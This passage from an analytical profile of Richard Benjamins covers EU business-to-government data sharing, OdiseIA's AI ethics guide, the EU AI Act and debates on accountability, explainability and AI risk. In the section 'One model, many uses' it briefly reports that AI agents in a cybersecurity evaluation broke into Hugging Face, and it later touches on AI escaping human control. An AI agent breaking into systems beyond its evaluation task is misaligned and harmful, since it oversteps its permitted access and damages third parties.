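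Several members worked for companies that such a law would affect, and Telefónica was already selling mobility data. The members still backed a legal duty, which makes it harder to dismiss the report as lobbying. But their principles also protected companies by barring public bodies from using the data to compete with them and by letting companies continue to sell the same data elsewhere.

The group also wanted public bodies to act on the findings where possible, but Benjamins was less confident that they would. In Telefónica's *The ins and outs of becoming a data-driven organization*, he wrote that governments lagged behind companies in digital transformation and that data could sometimes contradict a political agenda.

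The European Union's *Data Act* (2023), which has applied since September 2025, adopted part of the group's advice on compulsory sharing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to narrow it.

| | Expert group, 2020 | Data Act in force in 2026 | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | Companies must share | Companies must share if a public body cannot get the data in time by other means | The duty remains |
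| Other public purposes | A duty for purposes such as environmental protection | Non-personal data only, for a task set by law, after the public body has exhausted other means | No duty |
| Payment | Free for disasters, otherwise up to the market price | Free from larger companies in emergencies, otherwise fair compensation | Free from larger companies, while small ones may ask for compensation |

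Outside emergencies, the Data Act already exempts small companies, and a public body must normally try to buy the data at market rates first. A road authority that wanted Telefónica's mobility data would therefore usually have to buy it, as Highways England did. The proposal would make more difference where no company is willing to sell.

Stefaan Verhulst, another member of the expert group, objected to the proposal in Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?*. He argued that transport planning and climate modelling need a steady supply of data, which an "emergency button" cannot provide. A Council of the EU working document justifies the change on the grounds that the route for other purposes is uncertain and that deleting it simplifies the procedure. Verhulst reports that the Commission expects savings of €20 million. That is a modest sum if the change ends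 access to data that governments cannot get any other way, but experience with the Data Act is too limited to show how often that would happen.

As of December 2026, the proposal is not law. Tar (2026) reported in *EU Data Act overhaul narrows data requests, clarifies GDPR oversight* that a compromise text among the member states in May also narrowed the duties. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A draft opinion in the European Parliament (2026) would keep access for defined public purposes outside emergencies. Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and can then begin negotiating with the member states.

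The same package could affect the pseudonymised phone records that operators use to make their counts. Rudl writes that the Commission wanted to exempt pseudonymised data from EU data protection law. The member states preferred to leave the definition of personal data formally unchanged and add new rules on pseudonymisation.

### Climate and the environment

GSMA (2018), the mobile operators' trade association, described a system that Telefónica had developed to estimate air pollution from mobile phone data in São Paulo, a city of 12 million people. Cities usually monitor air quality with fixed air and traffic sensors or extensive manual surveys, both of which are expensive. Phones moving along a road show roughly how busy it is, and traffic causes much of a city's pollution. The estimates could help São Paulo decide where to restrict traffic, but the city would still need some sensors to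 check them, because phone data do not distinguish an electric bus from an old lorry.

In the expert group's report, Benjamins and Juan Murillo Arias of BBVA made a larger proposal, to pool anonymised and aggregated data from the members of BIDA for climate scientists. They both belonged to BIDA, a Spanish forum of about 20 large companies and public bodies, which was considering the idea. The scientists would use AI to look for unknown links between economic activity and measures against climate change. BIDA started discussing the idea with policymakers at the UN climate conference in Madrid in December 2019. Benjamins and Murillo Arias wanted the eventual users to commit from the start to operating the system if a pilot succeeded, because so much data sharing had never got beyond pilots.

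Benjamins has also pointed out that large AI models have a carbon footprint, since training and running them takes electricity. A climate project has to prevent more emissions than it causes. Counting phones on São Paulo's roads needs far less computing than training a large language model, so it has fewer emissions to offset. The net effect of BIDA's proposal would depend on which models the scientists trained, how often they ran them, and whether governments acted on the results.

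## OdiseIA, the EU AI Act and claims about AI risk

Benjamins helped found OdiseIA while he was still at Telefónica. Through it, he and others took the discussion of AI ethics to other companies, the government and the public. It opened on 17 September 2019 at Google's start-up campus in Madrid, with two senior government officials present. Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation whose director sat on the first board, described it as an independent, non-profit association of companies, universities, institutions and individuals. The board also included Idoia Salazar, a journalist and professor who is OdiseIA's president, as well as a colonel specialising in cybersecurity, a computer science professor and a former IBM engineer.

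OdiseIA's *GuIA de buenas prácticas en el uso de la inteligencia artificial ética* (2022) gives the fullest account of the association's early work and backers. By February 2022 OdiseIA had more than 200 individual members, admitted after an evaluation, and 11 corporate members. The guide's description of the association does not include the corporate members' names or fees.

### From a principle to practical advice

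GuIA, whose name combines the Spanish for "guide" and "AI", was OdiseIA's attempt to help companies put ethical principles into daily practice. Its team identified more than 150 initiatives on AI ethics around the world, studied 27 of them closely and drew eight principles from them. The team then matched the principles with the relevant law and with tools and procedures. The consulting firm PwC Spain worked on the project for free and sponsored it along with Google and Microsoft. Google, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica also contributed their own approaches.

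For privacy, OdiseIA starts with a general statement. Organisations should protect people's privacy throughout an AI system's life, and their data should be accurate and relevant to the project. It then turns to EU data protection law and lists what a company has to do. Suppose a hospital wants a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. Following the guide, it would:

1. appoint a data protection officer, because it handles personal data on a large scale
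2. build safeguards in from the start, for instance by leaving out diagnoses if the model works well without them
3. encrypt the records or replace patients' names with pseudonyms
4. assess the likely effects on patients if the project could put their rights at high risk
5. keep a record of how it uses the data.

A supplier outside the EU that offered the hospital such a model would have to follow the same rules.

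The law already required the hospital to do most of this. The guide is useful mainly because it puts the principle, the law and the tools in one place for lawyers, engineers and managers. It helps less with harder decisions, such as how much accuracy the hospital should give up to avoid using diagnoses. OdiseIA acknowledged that data protection law was unlikely to remedy all the harm from misuse of AI.

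OdiseIA planned to adapt the guide to ten sectors with more than 50 companies, starting with insurance, health and advertising. It had also taught AI and AI ethics to more than 100 public employees in 2021. They rated the course 8.8 out of 10, but this rating does not measure whether they handled AI differently afterwards.

### How independent OdiseIA is

OdiseIA is legally separate from Telefónica, and the guide credits Benjamins as part of OdiseIA's team, not Telefónica's. His Telefónica job was no secret, and Fundación Pablo VI gave both his posts when it reported on an OdiseIA event in 2020. The guide also thanks its sponsors by name. A harder test of OdiseIA's independence is whether it would publish something that one of its backers disliked.

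OdiseIA titled the guide's chapter on Telefónica a "success story", but the lessons in it came from Telefónica's own data and responsibility offices. One lesson describes building AI governance into product development as a successful method that Telefónica had tested. Telefónica has published no measured results for Responsible AI by Design that would support this.

OdiseIA's support for legislation is slightly better evidence of independence. Juan Manuel Belloto, who directed GuIA, wrote in the foreword that ethics was necessary but needed law alongside it. But Telefónica (2023) also wanted a legal framework, together with global guidelines and self-regulation, so OdiseIA could call for a law without contradicting Benjamins's employer.

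Salazar's roles raise a separate concern. According to the World Economic Forum, she has worked with the Spanish government on its AI sandbox, in which companies try out systems under official supervision, and on the design of its AI supervisory agency. She and Benjamins also run RAIght.ai, which sells software for managing the risks that such an agency supervises. Few people know this field well, so some overlap is hard to avoid, and there is no sign that she misused her position. But OdiseIA is more convincing as a forum for companies to exchange advice than as a judge of them.

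### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act was still a proposal when OdiseIA published its guide. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, as a panellist notes in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies*. For most AI, a company's duties under it depend on what the company uses the system for.

| Risk class | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour and treating them unfairly as a result | Banned |
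| High | Selecting job applicants | Manage risks, check the data, keep records and ensure human oversight |
| Limited | A customer-service chatbot | Tell people that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | A spam filter | Almost none |

A model used to decide which Telefónica customers may pay for a phone in instalments would probably count as high-risk, because the Act puts most assessments of people's creditworthiness in that class.

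The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The maker must document the model, give those companies the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Makers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

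The Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine those makers since August 2026. Most duties for high-risk uses were also due to start that month, but the technical standards companies needed were late, and the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts.

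Benjamins had expected companies to have trouble with the original dates. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Organizations Face Challenges in Timely Compliance With the EU AI Act* (2024), he said that two years was "just about the minimum an organization needs" and that many would struggle. In the review's panel, 20% thought that organisations would be ready for the requirements of the next 12 months, while 47% disagreed. He was more positive in the review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* (2024), saying that the law was already leading many organisations to expand their risk management, though at very different speeds.

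The delay partly supports his view, but the standards were also late, so nobody knows whether two years would have been enough with clear instructions. Rainer Hoffmann, chief data officer at the German energy company EnBW, said a large company has to find all its uses of AI, decide which ones the law covers, interpret requirements that are still ambiguous and check every new system. Benjamins has a commercial interest in compliance being difficult through RAIght.ai, but Hoffmann, whose company would have to comply, was at least as doubtful.

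### One model, many uses

The Act's risk classes are close to Benjamins's own view of how to assess AI. He told MIT Sloan Management Review that AI by itself is "neither responsible nor irresponsible", and that only applying it to a use case makes it one or the other. A company should therefore reassess a generative model for each new use. His examples were a medical chatbot, a service that answers questions about public services, and software that fills in forms.

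Benjamins wrote that assessing a model without a use in mind would be "either too restrictive or too permissive". Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 2% of the time. On a town hall's website, a typical mistake might send someone to the wrong office, while in a medical chatbot it might lead a patient to take a dangerous dose. If a company accepted any model with an error rate below 5%, it would approve both products, and if it required a rate below 0.1%, it would reject both. The error rate may also differ between the two products, because a model that knows office opening hours may know much less about medicine.

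This was his reason for rejecting the claim that most responsible AI programmes were unprepared for generative AI. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Are Responsible AI Programs Ready for Generative AI?* (2023), 63% of the 19 panellists accepted the claim. Radhika Alla of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, was concerned about training data from unknown internet sources. Philip Dawson, head of AI policy at Armilla AI, said that most companies did not assess the risks of their AI suppliers or the suppliers' products. Benjamins described what an "adequate" programme does, but the claim was about most programmes, and Dawson's point suggests that many were not adequate.

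A general assistant is also hard to assess in this way. An employee may use it to translate a letter and then to check a contract, and the employer cannot assess every use beforehand. The employer can forbid the riskiest uses, but then has to find out whether employees obey.

Some dangers also exist before there is any product to assess, because a model can be good at finding security flaws before its maker decides what to sell. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Benjamins could reply that an evaluation is also a use, and that a company should assess its risks like those of any other use. But to do that, the company would have to examine the model itself to learn what it can do beyond its assigned task. Checks on each product would also come too late if somebody stole the model, or if its maker had already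 let anyone download it.

### Who answers for the model

By 2025, Benjamins was putting more emphasis on AI makers. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Hold General-Purpose AI Producers Accountable* (2025), he said that any company should be accountable for how it develops its products. He thought this applied even more to general-purpose AI, because millions of people use it and it has a huge impact on business, society, the planet and work. In the same article, 73% of the panel agreed that makers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek can be held accountable for how they develop their products.

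His two positions are consistent if each organisation is responsible for what it controls. The model's maker would be responsible for its training data, security and testing, and a hospital for deciding to let patients use it. While still at Telefónica, Benjamins pointed out that the AI Act gives makers and users separate responsibilities.

The positions conflict if assessing each use is supposed to be enough, because nobody can tell whether a maker has done its job without examining the model. Benjamins had said that a programme that evaluates the technology in isolation is "not appropriate for generative AI", because it is impossible to assess the responsible *use* of a system without knowing the use. That reason is true, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion, since a maker can still test whether its model helps people to build weapons. His views are consistent if he accepts checks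 on both the model and its uses. The AI Act requires both, but Benjamins's published answers don't explain what a maker should have to test.

Dividing responsibility is harder after something has gone wrong. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the model may have been trained on bad data, the hospital may have given it an outdated leaflet, or the patient may have typed the wrong weight. Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at the airline group IAG, told the review that these causes are hard to separate. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company Instalily, argued that a carmaker is not to blame for every reckless driver. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank replied that carmakers still have to meet safety standards, even though drivers need training. Gupta's comparison is closer to the AI Act and to what Benjamins said in 2025.

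### Explanations and human oversight

Benjamins also wants the people who supervise AI to understand its decisions. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* (2025), he said that a doctor should not accept an AI system's diagnosis without understanding the reason for it, because such systems make mistakes. He had the same concern about systems that decide who gets a loan or a school place, or that estimate how likely someone is to commit benefit fraud. Of the 30 panellists, 77% took a similar view, disagreeing that effective human oversight reduces the need for explanations. Several warned that without an explanation, the supervisor may simply approve whatever the machine recommends.

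This is a good rule for loans, because a refused applicant needs to know what to challenge. It is less clearly right for medicine. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show they work, even though nobody fully understands how, and a diagnostic system could earn trust in the same way. An explanation can also be convincing but wrong. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute said that explanations are sometimes impossible, and that strong oversight and expert knowledge matter more in those cases.

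AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, make the rule harder to follow. A doctor can consider the reasons for one diagnosis, but nobody can review the reasons for each of the thousand steps an agent takes overnight. A company would have to decide which steps, such as making payments or deleting files, need a person's approval, and limit what the agent can do without that approval.

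### Existential risk and hype

Benjamins has also written for general readers about what to believe about AI. He and Idoia Salazar wrote *The Myth of the Algorithm*, which Global CIO Forum's page on Salazar lists with the subtitle "Tales and truths of Artificial Intelligence". The World Economic Forum names him as an author of *The Algorithm and I*, a guide to how humans and artificial beings can live together.

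In 2023 he also published an article with Yaiza Rubio and Chema Alonso, both then at Telefónica, on the social and ethical challenges of the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were promoting heavily in the early 2020s. Headsets can record where people look and how they move, so there was good reason to consider privacy early. But the metaverse attracted far fewer people than its promoters had hoped, and most of these concerns have not been tested on a large scale.

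Benjamins described four harms of AI to MIT Sloan Management Review: discrimination, opaque decisions, people's loss of autonomy and the energy that large models use. In those answers he did not mention human extinction or AI escaping human control. The omission is understandable in advice to companies, which can correct a biased credit model this year, but it is not an argument that those larger risks are small.

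OdiseIA wrote in its 2022 guide that AI was far from the "singularity", which it defined as machines becoming aware of themselves and able to do the same tasks as people. But it called for strict limits so that AI would not learn, evolve or multiply so much that it ended up dominating humanity. Benjamins was one of the guide's many contributors, and the passage has no named author, so it is not evidence of his view.

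Self-awareness is a poor test of this danger. Researchers who fear losing control of AI mostly worry about capable systems that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended, and a system can do that without being conscious. Sceptics reply that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming and makes the technology sound more powerful than it is. They have a point about attention, but their claim of exaggeration is less persuasive now that agents can break into other organisations' computers.

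When it launched OdiseIA4Human in October 2026, OdiseIA called for less "paralysing fear" and more shared responsibility. It argued that people need to agree on which values to protect, what limits to set and what future they want before they ask technology to align with their values. It plans a report on AI and work from 2027 to 2030, a competition to invent future professions, an international community and a summit on 23 February 2027.

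Agreement among people would help with questions such as how much of a teacher's job to give to a machine. Requiring it first is strange, though, because people have always disagreed about values, and almost everyone already agrees on some limits. For example, an AI system should not break into a stranger's computer, but developers do not yet know how to make sure that a very capable one never will.

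The campaign is OdiseIA's, and it does not show that Benjamins has changed his mind about existential risk. The clearest development in his own published views is his attention in 2025 to the companies that make general-purpose models.
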